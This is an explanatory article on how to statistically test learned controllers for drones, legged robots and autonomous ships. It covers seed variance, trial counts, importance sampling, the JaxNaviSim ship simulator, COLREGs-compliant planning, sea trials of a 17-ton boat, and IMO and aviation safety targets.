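The repaired drone was unsafe in 0.87% of its 60,000 readings. If the readings were independent, this score would have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.04 percentage points. If all the unsafe readings came from one of the 50 runs, the standard error calculated from the runs would be 0.87 points, about 23 times larger. If they were spread evenly over half of the runs, it would be 0.12 points.

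### Testing one controller or a training method

More runs give a better estimate for one trained controller, but they don't show how a retrained one would behave. Training starts from random weights and involves random choices throughout. These all depend on a number called the seed, and two seeds can produce controllers that behave very differently.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured this on eight simulated tasks, including a humanoid moving under a low ceiling and a six-legged robot that must keep some of its feet off the ground. They trained eight reinforcement learning methods, each with 20 seeds per task, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average final score from different numbers of seeds. The table gives half the width of that interval as a percentage of the average, combining reward and safety cost.

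| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | about 40% |
| 5 | about 22% |

The interval narrowed slowly beyond five seeds. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where training sometimes failed to produce a useful controller. Using few seeds can also hide the variation. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three controllers happened to perform alike, which a researcher could not have known from those three results alone.

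In their main experiments, Tomilin and colleagues averaged the final reward and cost over 128 test runs. With three seeds, that would make 384 runs per method but only three independent results about the method itself, and more test runs would not increase that number. Using twenty seeds was practical because CRAX runs on graphics processors, at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium.

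Whether variation between runs or between training seeds matters more depends on the claim. An operator who will fly one particular network needs many runs of that network, but doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out. A researcher who says that one repair method is safer than another needs results from many seeds. Yu and colleagues report averages over 50 runs with no breakdown by training seed, so their results are better evidence about the controllers they tested than about how well the repair would work if repeated.

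Training several controllers with different seeds also raises the risk that one passes by chance. If a developer trains 12 controllers that all fall just short of Jiang and Yang's requirement and submits every one, the chance that at least one is approved is about 62%. Retesting the approved controller on fresh runs would catch most such cases.

### Common practice in robot learning

Abuelsamen found that tests on physical robots are usually far too small to support precise claims. Of the 113 papers in the review, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of those do not state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials and the most common number is 10. Even with 20 trials per method, a difference of 20 percentage points between two methods is not statistically significant.

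The review recommends the Wilson interval for reporting a success rate. A simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width when every trial succeeds, even if there were only ten trials. For ten successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Abuelsamen proposes 100 physical trials per task and condition, which gives a 95% interval of at most about ten percentage points either side of the measured success rate. Comparing two controllers takes fewer trials if both are run from the same starting conditions. Abuelsamen proposes 57 matched pairs (114 trials) to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one, compared with 186 trials without matching. These numbers are calculated on the assumption that the two controllers have different outcomes in 30% of starting conditions, and nobody has yet run the full protocol.

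Abuelsamen cites sources with different recommendations. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend procedures, such as writing down the success criteria in advance and having someone else score the trials without knowing which controller is running. A team at the Toyota Research Institute asks for specific numbers of trials, 50 on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task and condition. The team warns that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

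Snyder and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed by scoring partial progress. In one comparison, they needed 18 trials with a continuous score to establish a difference that would have taken 80 yes-or-no trials. For a drone, the score could be its closest distance to another vehicle in each run. Testers would then need fewer runs to tell which of two controllers keeps a greater distance, but to estimate a collision probability from those distances, they would have to assume how rare the closest approaches are.

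If a researcher checks an ordinary interval after every trial and stops when the result looks good, the interval is wrong more often than its stated 5%. Snyder and colleagues use intervals that remain valid no matter when the test stops. Jiang and Yang also check after every run, which is partly why a controller just below the requirement passes their test 8% of the time.

These recommendations suit tasks that robots often fail. For collision avoidance, 100 trials are still few, since completing them all without a failure would only suggest that the failure probability is below 3%.

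### Looking for rare failures

A tester can reduce the number of runs needed by using importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur. The tester then corrects for this by weighting each failure by the normal probability of its conditions divided by the probability with which they were drawn.

Suppose that 1% of a drone's starting states are in heavy traffic, one in ten of those leads to a collision, and no other states do. The true failure probability is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would contain about one collision. The tester instead draws half of the runs from heavy traffic and half from all starting states. About 505 runs now start in heavy traffic, which is 50.5 times the normal number, and about 50 end in a collision. Each collision counts as 1/50.5 of a failure, so the weighted total is about one failure in 1,000 runs, or 0.1%. The estimate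 is the same, but it is based on about 50 collisions instead of one.

The ordinary half of the runs is a safeguard. If the controller also failed in some quiet part of the city, a tester who drew only from heavy traffic would never find those failures, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of a problem. With the mixture, the test can still find such a failure, which counts double because the tester drew those conditions half as often as normal.

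Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a mixture of this kind to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. Their program first explores the starting states to learn where failures occur, then samples that region more heavily. The benefit depended on how well the program learned this region. In a car-following task, where the failures were clustered near the edge of the starting set, the limit approached the true value of 0.845% much faster than with ordinary sampling. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the learned region missed some failures. After a million samples, the limit was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without, compared with a true value of about 1.37%.

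Failures were much rarer in the simulated four-legged robot tested in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), at about 3.6 in 10,000 runs. At that rate, ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures. The researchers trained a network to predict which bumps and hollows in the ground were risky, placed more of those in the robot's path, and weighted the results to correct for this. From about 120,000 runs per controller, they estimated that their improved controller failed 59% less often than the original.

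He and colleagues used the same risk network to choose training data, to decide when a specialist controller should take over, and to select the test conditions. Terrain that the network wrongly rated as harmless would therefore be rare in both training and testing. When risk-guided sampling was active, they chose only 1% of the terrain uniformly. A failure on overlooked terrain would seldom appear, but when it did, it could count up to 100 times at a single step and make the estimate jump.

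Weighting can also greatly reduce the effective size of a small sample. In a test with a physical robot arm, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials. By a standard measure of how uneven the weights are, these were equivalent to about 12 ordinary trials, although that measure doesn't directly show how precise the estimated failure rate is.

The largest reduction in sampling comes from work on language models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated how often these models produce certain rare outputs. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The same gain would cut three million drone runs to fewer than 4,000, but the method alters the model's own weights to make the event more common, and the paper doesn't test it on vehicles.

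Some methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two failure-seeking methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random simulation had found none. Such a search is useful for repair, since a single failure shows that something needs fixing. To estimate the failure rate, a tester also has to know how likely each set of conditions is in normal use.

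### The conditions behind the percentage

Every bound in this section applies only to the distribution of conditions the runs were drawn from. Jiang and Yang note that a controller they approve under one mix of disturbances may be much less reliable under another.

A change in the mix of conditions can change the failure rate even if every condition appeared in the test. If a drone fails in 0.1% of calm runs and 5% of windy ones, and a tenth of the test runs are windy, its overall failure rate is 0.59%. In a week of constant wind, the rate rises to 5%. The mix also matters when a test produces no failures. Two hundred runs without a failure put the overall failure probability below 1.5%, but if only 20 of them were windy, the upper limit for windy flights is 14%. The runs give no limit for a kind of weather that the simulator never produces.

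## Ships in recorded traffic and on real water

Recording real traffic is one way to get a realistic mix of test conditions. In *JAXNAVISIM*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) built a ship simulator from a year of traffic in the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. The data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, speed, course and heading by radio. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore supplied the broadcasts for 2024, which Pham and colleagues turned into a public dataset of about 141 million records from more than 30,000 vessels.

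The dataset covers eight regions. Four are groups of anchorages, where ships move slowly among others at anchor. Two are stretches of the strait's one-way shipping lanes, and the other two are areas where ships join, leave or cross those lanes.

### Steering one ship through a recorded day

Each run in JaxNaviSim is based on a real passage by a large cargo ship or tanker. The simulated ship starts where the real one entered the region, and the controller must steer it to where the real one anchored or left. Every 10 seconds, the controller receives the recent movements of its own ship and of the ten nearest vessels within one nautical mile, then chooses how far to move and turn. In the main anchorage tests, the other ships follow their recorded tracks and don't react to the controlled ship. Pham and colleagues trained on traffic from January to September and tested on traffic from October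 to December.

The goal-reaching rate is the share of runs in which the ship comes close enough to its destination (within 100 metres, for example) in the time allowed. The collision rate is the share of runs in which its hull, drawn from the real ship's length and width, overlaps another hull at any point. One minus the collision rate is a run-based safety rate. The simulated ship sails on after a collision, so a run can count as both a collision and a success.

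This traffic is far more realistic than that of the older task, in which 32 scripted ships follow randomly generated routes. The busiest anchorage group typically has 111 ships at rest. Training passages average about 14 minutes in one anchorage group and 68 minutes in the eastern shipping lanes, compared with 200 seconds for runs in the older task.

The ship is less realistic than the older task's in one respect. The older task has equations for thrust and turning, but in JaxNaviSim's basic motion model the ship moves by the amount the controller chose, within loose limits, so a simulated tanker could brake harder than a real one. The simulator also offers other motion models, including one with a delayed response to steering, and it can add sea currents.

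### Better arrival, same collisions

Pham and colleagues first trained a network by imitation, teaching it to copy the recorded ships' movements, and then tried to improve it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for the four anchorage groups, including those for one of the reinforcement learning methods, QC-FQL. The last column is for the imitation controller with an added safety component, Predictive Action Refinement (PAR).

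| Anchorage group | Imitation: reached goal / collided | Reinforcement learning: reached goal / collided | Imitation with PAR: reached goal / collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 89.4% / 20.4% | 92.0% / 20.3% | 89.6% / 1.1% |
| AESPA | 93.1% / 45.1% | 96.2% / 44.6% | 92.6% / 3.4% |
| AEPBC | 89.8% / 27.8% | 94.3% / 27.5% | 90.6% / 1.9% |
| AWW | 77.7% / 25.4% | 85.8% / 24.0% | 81.5% / 2.3% |

Across the four groups, QC-FQL and a second method, ReinFlow, raised goal reaching by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, but their collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of the imitation controller's. In AESPA, the imitation controller's goal-reaching and collision rates add up to 138%, so it must have both collided and reached its goal in at least 38% of runs, which the goal-reaching rate alone would count as successes.

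Reinforcement learning didn't reduce collisions even though the reward penalizes them, and the reason isn't clear. It may be that both methods keep the new controller close to the imitation controller. QC-FQL also learns from recorded passages, which probably contain few collisions. But training without the tie to imitation produced worse results. In AEW, a controller trained with plain PPO reached its goal in 34% of runs on average and collided in 43%, and results varied widely between training seeds.

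PAR works while the ship is sailing and doesn't change the network. At each step it does the following:

1. It forecasts where the observed neighbours will be over a short period, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
2. It checks whether the network's planned movements would bring the ship's hull into contact with any of them.
3. If they would not, it normally lets the plan go ahead. It can still replace a plan that makes little progress near the goal.
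4. Otherwise, it tries a small set of slowdowns, turns and routes towards the goal, and picks the collision-free one that makes the most progress. If none is collision-free, it picks the one that leaves the most room.

This resembles a shield but has no proof of safety, because a neighbour may change course and the danger may lie beyond the forecast. It still cut collisions by 91% to 94.5%. In AEW it removed 98% of collisions with anchored ships and 76% of those with moving ships. Combined with the overall reduction, these figures imply that roughly five in six of the imitation controller's collisions there were with anchored ships. Most of those collisions therefore can't be explained by the fact that recorded ships don't react, since an anchored ship wouldn't have moved in reality either.

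PAR's remaining collision rates would mean many collisions in real traffic, even though they look small. The test data contain 21,341 passages through the four anchorage groups in 92 days. If a controller with PAR had steered each of those ships and collided at the measured rates, there would have been about 460 collisions, or five a day.

The simulator may also make PAR's task slightly too easy. Ships in the dataset report their position about every three minutes, and the simulator joins the reported positions with straight lines. Between reports, a recorded ship therefore moves much as PAR assumes, even if the real ship was turning.

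Ships can come uncomfortably close even when they do not collide. In AESPA, the typical closest distance between the controlled ship and another was 76 metres in the recorded passages, 8.5 metres with the imitation controller and 31.6 metres with PAR.

### Passing safely and obeying the rules

Captains also have to follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as COLREGs, which date from 1972. For two power-driven ships on course to collide in open water, the rules distinguish three kinds of encounter:

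- Head-on: both ships turn to starboard (right), so that they pass each other on the left.
- Crossing: the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, normally by turning to starboard.
- Overtaking: the faster ship gives way and may pass on either side.

In a crossing or overtaking encounter, one ship must give way, and the other, called the stand-on ship, must keep its course and speed. The give-way ship has to turn far enough for the stand-on ship's crew to notice.

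A controller can break these rules without hitting anything. It might give way too late, or speed up and cut across the other ship's bow. If it is steering the stand-on ship, it might swerve when it should hold its course, and so spoil the other captain's manoeuvre. JaxNaviSim's measures don't detect any of these violations. A replayed ship keeps to its track whatever the controller does, so a risky pass that would have alarmed a real crew is not penalised as long as the hulls don't overlap.

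Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) build the rules directly into a planner, without a learned controller, in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*. The planner works out which velocities would lead to a collision if the other ship kept its course and speed. These velocities form a cone, and the ship can avoid a collision by choosing a velocity on either side of it. Where the rules require a turn to starboard, the planner allows only velocities on that side. It also treats shallow water as an obstacle so that the ship doesn't run aground. They have tested it only in simulation.

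### Training on violations

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, train a controller on situations in which it breaks the rules. They turn each rule into a formula with deadlines. If a collision course has lasted for 60 seconds, the give-way ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds, and the danger must be over within 150 seconds. Their simulated ship needs at least 53 seconds to turn 20 degrees from a straight course, which leaves at most 22 of the 75 seconds to start the turn.

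The formula also produces a number for how close a run came to breaking the rule. During training, a search program adjusts the movements of a second ship to make that number as low as possible. If the two ships never meet, the program first steers them into an encounter, then looks for a version in which the controller breaks the rule. The second ship must obey the rules, so any violation comes from the controller. These scenarios go into a pool of 1,024 on which the controller trains, and new ones replace the oldest as the controller improves.

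Müller and colleagues compared three search methods with ordinary training on random scenarios, using ten seeds for each. They tested all the controllers on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 hard ones that the searches generated. The table gives the range across the three search methods. An "encounter" here means a situation in which the controlled ship has to give way.

| | Ordinary training | Training on violations |
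|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Random scenarios: had an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random scenarios: obeyed the rules in an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random scenarios: broke a rule, out of all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Hard scenarios: obeyed the rules in an encounter | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Hard scenarios: broke a rule, out of all runs | 42.4% | 13.2–13.3% |

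The controllers trained on violations were clearly better at handling encounters. In random scenarios, though, they also had more encounters, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only slightly, by less than the typical variation between seeds. A port authority would probably care about violations per voyage, and the random scenarios show little benefit on that measure.

In the hard scenarios, the new method does much better on both measures, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the scenarios came from the pools on which its controllers had trained. The ordinary controller had never seen them.

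The time limit may exaggerate the drop in goal reaching. The goal is about 10 kilometres away and a run lasts 20 minutes. The direct trip takes nearly 17 minutes at the top of the preferred speed range, so a wide detour can make the ship late. Still, a controller that completes fewer than half of its trips in time isn't ready for use.

The experiments involve only two ships and test the controlled ship only on its duty to give way. With more ships, the rules can conflict. For example, a ship might have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn for another crossing its path. Müller and colleagues say their method can't handle such traffic until someone writes formal rules that can always be satisfied.

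### A 17-ton boat at sea

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a controller entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real 17-ton jet-powered boat designed to sail without a crew. To their knowledge, this was the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of this size.

The learned controller chooses one of 18 headings, and a conventional controller turns that choice into throttle and rudder commands. Before each choice, a program removes the headings that it predicts would soon lead to a collision. The network's input is a short history of observations and a map-like image of the surroundings.

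In simulation, the boat had to cross a 2 km by 2 km area with three fixed and three moving obstacles. It reached its goal without a collision in 93% of runs along a coastline and 90% of runs into a port. The rates were 83% and 77% for a controller whose reward included the COLREGs, and 70% and 67% for a classical collision-avoidance method without learning.

These percentages all match whole numbers of successes out of 30 runs, which fits the paper's description of ten runs for each of three training seeds. With 30 runs, 28 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 79% to 98%. The lead over the COLREGs controller on the coastline is only three runs.

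Cui and colleagues give no such figures for the trials at sea. They plot the boat's tracks and describe its navigation as collision-free and smooth, but they don't name the waters or report how many trials they ran, how long these lasted, what share succeeded or whether the operator ever took over. At the fixed speed of 10 knots, the boat would cross the test area in about six and a half minutes, so each trial was probably short. Even 29 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below 10%, with 95% confidence.

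The "congested waters" in the trials were partly virtual. The coastline and fixed obstacles were copied from the simulator's map and laid over open water, but the controller also took account of real vessels detected by AIS. A qualified operator stayed on board and could switch to manual control at any time. This is a sensible way to test an unproven controller, because hitting a virtual breakwater does no damage. The trials show that the controller could handle a real boat's motion, but not that it could detect a real breakwater.

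### Why a simulated score may not carry over

Ship dynamics are the first source of the sim-to-real gap. A ship takes a long time to stop or turn, and currents push it sideways. Cui and colleagues prepared for this with domain randomisation, varying the simulator's properties during training so that the controller doesn't rely on exact values. They gave the current a new main direction and strength in every training run, and made it fluctuate during the run.

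The sea trials included two weakened versions of the controller. The one trained without randomisation steered an oscillating course, while the one without a history of observations did much worse, with erratic manoeuvres and collisions (presumably with virtual obstacles). A single observation can't show how a current has been pushing the boat or how the boat responded to the last command. The program that removes dangerous headings gave only partial protection, because it assumes the boat will move in a straight line.

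Sensors add their own errors. PAR stopped reducing collisions when Pham and colleagues added random errors of 10 metres or more to the neighbours' positions at each step. This may be because such errors look like movement. If an anchored ship appears 10 metres too far west in one reading and 10 metres too far east ten seconds later, it seems to be moving at 2 metres per second. Patil and colleagues allow for errors by widening the cone of forbidden velocities, which protects the ship as long as the errors stay within the assumed limits.

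Delay matters for similar reasons. At 10 knots, a boat travels about 5 metres during each second between a measurement and the rudder's response. Cui and colleagues added small random disturbances to observations and commands during training, whereas JaxNaviSim's basic model applies each command exactly as given.

The behaviour of other ships may be the hardest part to simulate. In the shipping lanes and crossings, Pham and colleagues had copies of one controller steer every qualifying ship at once, so that all of these ships could react. Collision rates were generally higher than when the controller steered one ship among recorded ones. The imitation controller collided in 10% to 14% of these runs. However, identical controllers aren't a realistic substitute for human captains, who know the COLREGs and can talk to one another by radio.

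A drone experiment shows how a machine can respond when its model turns out to be wrong. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had a quadrotor learn to follow a vertical path near the ground during real flights. They used reachability analysis on a simple model to find a region in which the drone could stay safe, and a safety controller took over only near the edge of that region. The drone learned the task without crashing.

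Fisac and colleagues then switched on a fan, which the model did not include. A safety controller that relied on the model without checking it could let the drone hit the ground. Their full system compared the drone's actual motion with the model's predictions, detected the mismatch and moved the drone away from the disturbed area. Sim2Sea leaves this kind of check to the human operator.

### Testing a new controller on an old one's records

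Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in safety guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which Sim2Sea uses. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, add an external guarantee with a statistical test called Dejavu. The test applies when a controller trained in simulation might replace a safe one already in use. It uses only records of the old controller to estimate how the new one would perform, so the new controller doesn't have to be deployed before it passes.

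The method is another form of importance sampling. Suppose the old controller turns to starboard in half of its encounters with other ships, and the candidate would do so in 80%. Each recorded starboard turn counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each port turn counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If 1,000 recorded encounters include 10 near misses after starboard turns and 50 after port turns, the weighted total is 16 + 20 = 36. The candidate's estimated rate of near misses is therefore 3.6%, compared with 6% for the old controller.

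In a real run there are many decisions, so the weight is a product of one ratio per step:

weight at step t = product over steps 0 to t of (candidate's probability of the recorded action / old controller's probability of it)

Dejavu multiplies the cost at each step by this weight and calculates an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. The limit remains valid however often someone checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit falls below the permitted cost. The candidate then replaces the old controller, and Dejavu uses the new controller's records to test the next candidate.

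Each test has a small chance of approving an unsafe controller, and over many updates these chances would add up. Tangri and Calliess therefore limit the total chance over the system's lifetime and allot a smaller share of it to each successive test (one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, which add up to one). In their experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller was at most 10%, including the chance that the first one was unsafe.

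The accuracy of the simulator doesn't affect this guarantee. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more records to pass it. But the guarantee does depend on several other assumptions:

- The first controller is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The weights also have a known maximum, so the old controller must sometimes choose the actions that the candidate prefers.
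- Nobody used the current controller's records or test results to train or choose the candidate.
- The recorded runs are independent, with the same distribution of starting states and the same dynamics throughout.

The limit on weights is hard to meet in long runs. If the candidate is 1% more likely than the old controller to choose each recorded action, a run of 500 steps has a weight of about 145. The amount of data needed grows with the largest weight allowed, so the candidate has to stay close to the old controller. The last assumption would also be hard to meet at sea, where weather and traffic change with the seasons. If a human crew takes the place of the old controller, nobody knows the exact probabilities of its actions.

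"Safe" here means only that the expected cost is within a budget, so rare, serious failures are still possible.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazards on its way to a goal, and a small grid world with icy tiles. Each task had two simulators, an optimistic one for training and another that stood in for the real world. Over 20 seeds, Dejavu met its guarantee on every task and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test of the same general kind was also safe but allowed so few changes that its controllers barely improved. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

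Nobody has yet shown that the test is practical on a physical machine. On the two robot tasks, the methods that used "real" data could use up to 10 million steps. A boat that makes one decision per second would have to sail continuously for about 116 days to take that many steps.

### What regulators ask for

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships. It isn't mandatory yet, but IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring that into force in January 2032. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*,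 which analyses a late draft, notes that a ship can count as autonomous even with a crew on board.

The code's general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code sets requirements for design, approval and operation, and emphasises risk assessment, robust systems, cybersecurity and remote operations centres. A master has overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when working from shore. An autonomous ship must also meet existing international rules on matters such as fire safety and search and rescue.

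IMO's announcement gives no maximum collision rate, so it doesn't set a benchmark score that a controller must reach. Comparing a controller with conventional ships would require accident rates for similar ships in similar waters, and a simulator whose collision rates match them. JaxNaviSim could partly help, because its recorded passages show how human crews handled the same traffic. However, a controller that collides in 1% to 3% of passages does so much more often than conventional ships that the exact accident rate hardly affects the comparison.

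Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a catastrophic system failure on a large passenger aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Small delivery drones come under different rules. Demonstrating the passenger-aircraft target through flights alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, which is far more than test runs can provide.

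Aircraft makers therefore rely on analysis as well as tests. They work out how each component can fail, how often it does, and which combinations of failures would be catastrophic, and they must show that no single failure would be catastrophic. This works well for pumps and sensors with known failure rates, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network that commands a wrong turn in an unusual encounter, because no component has broken and there is no known failure rate.
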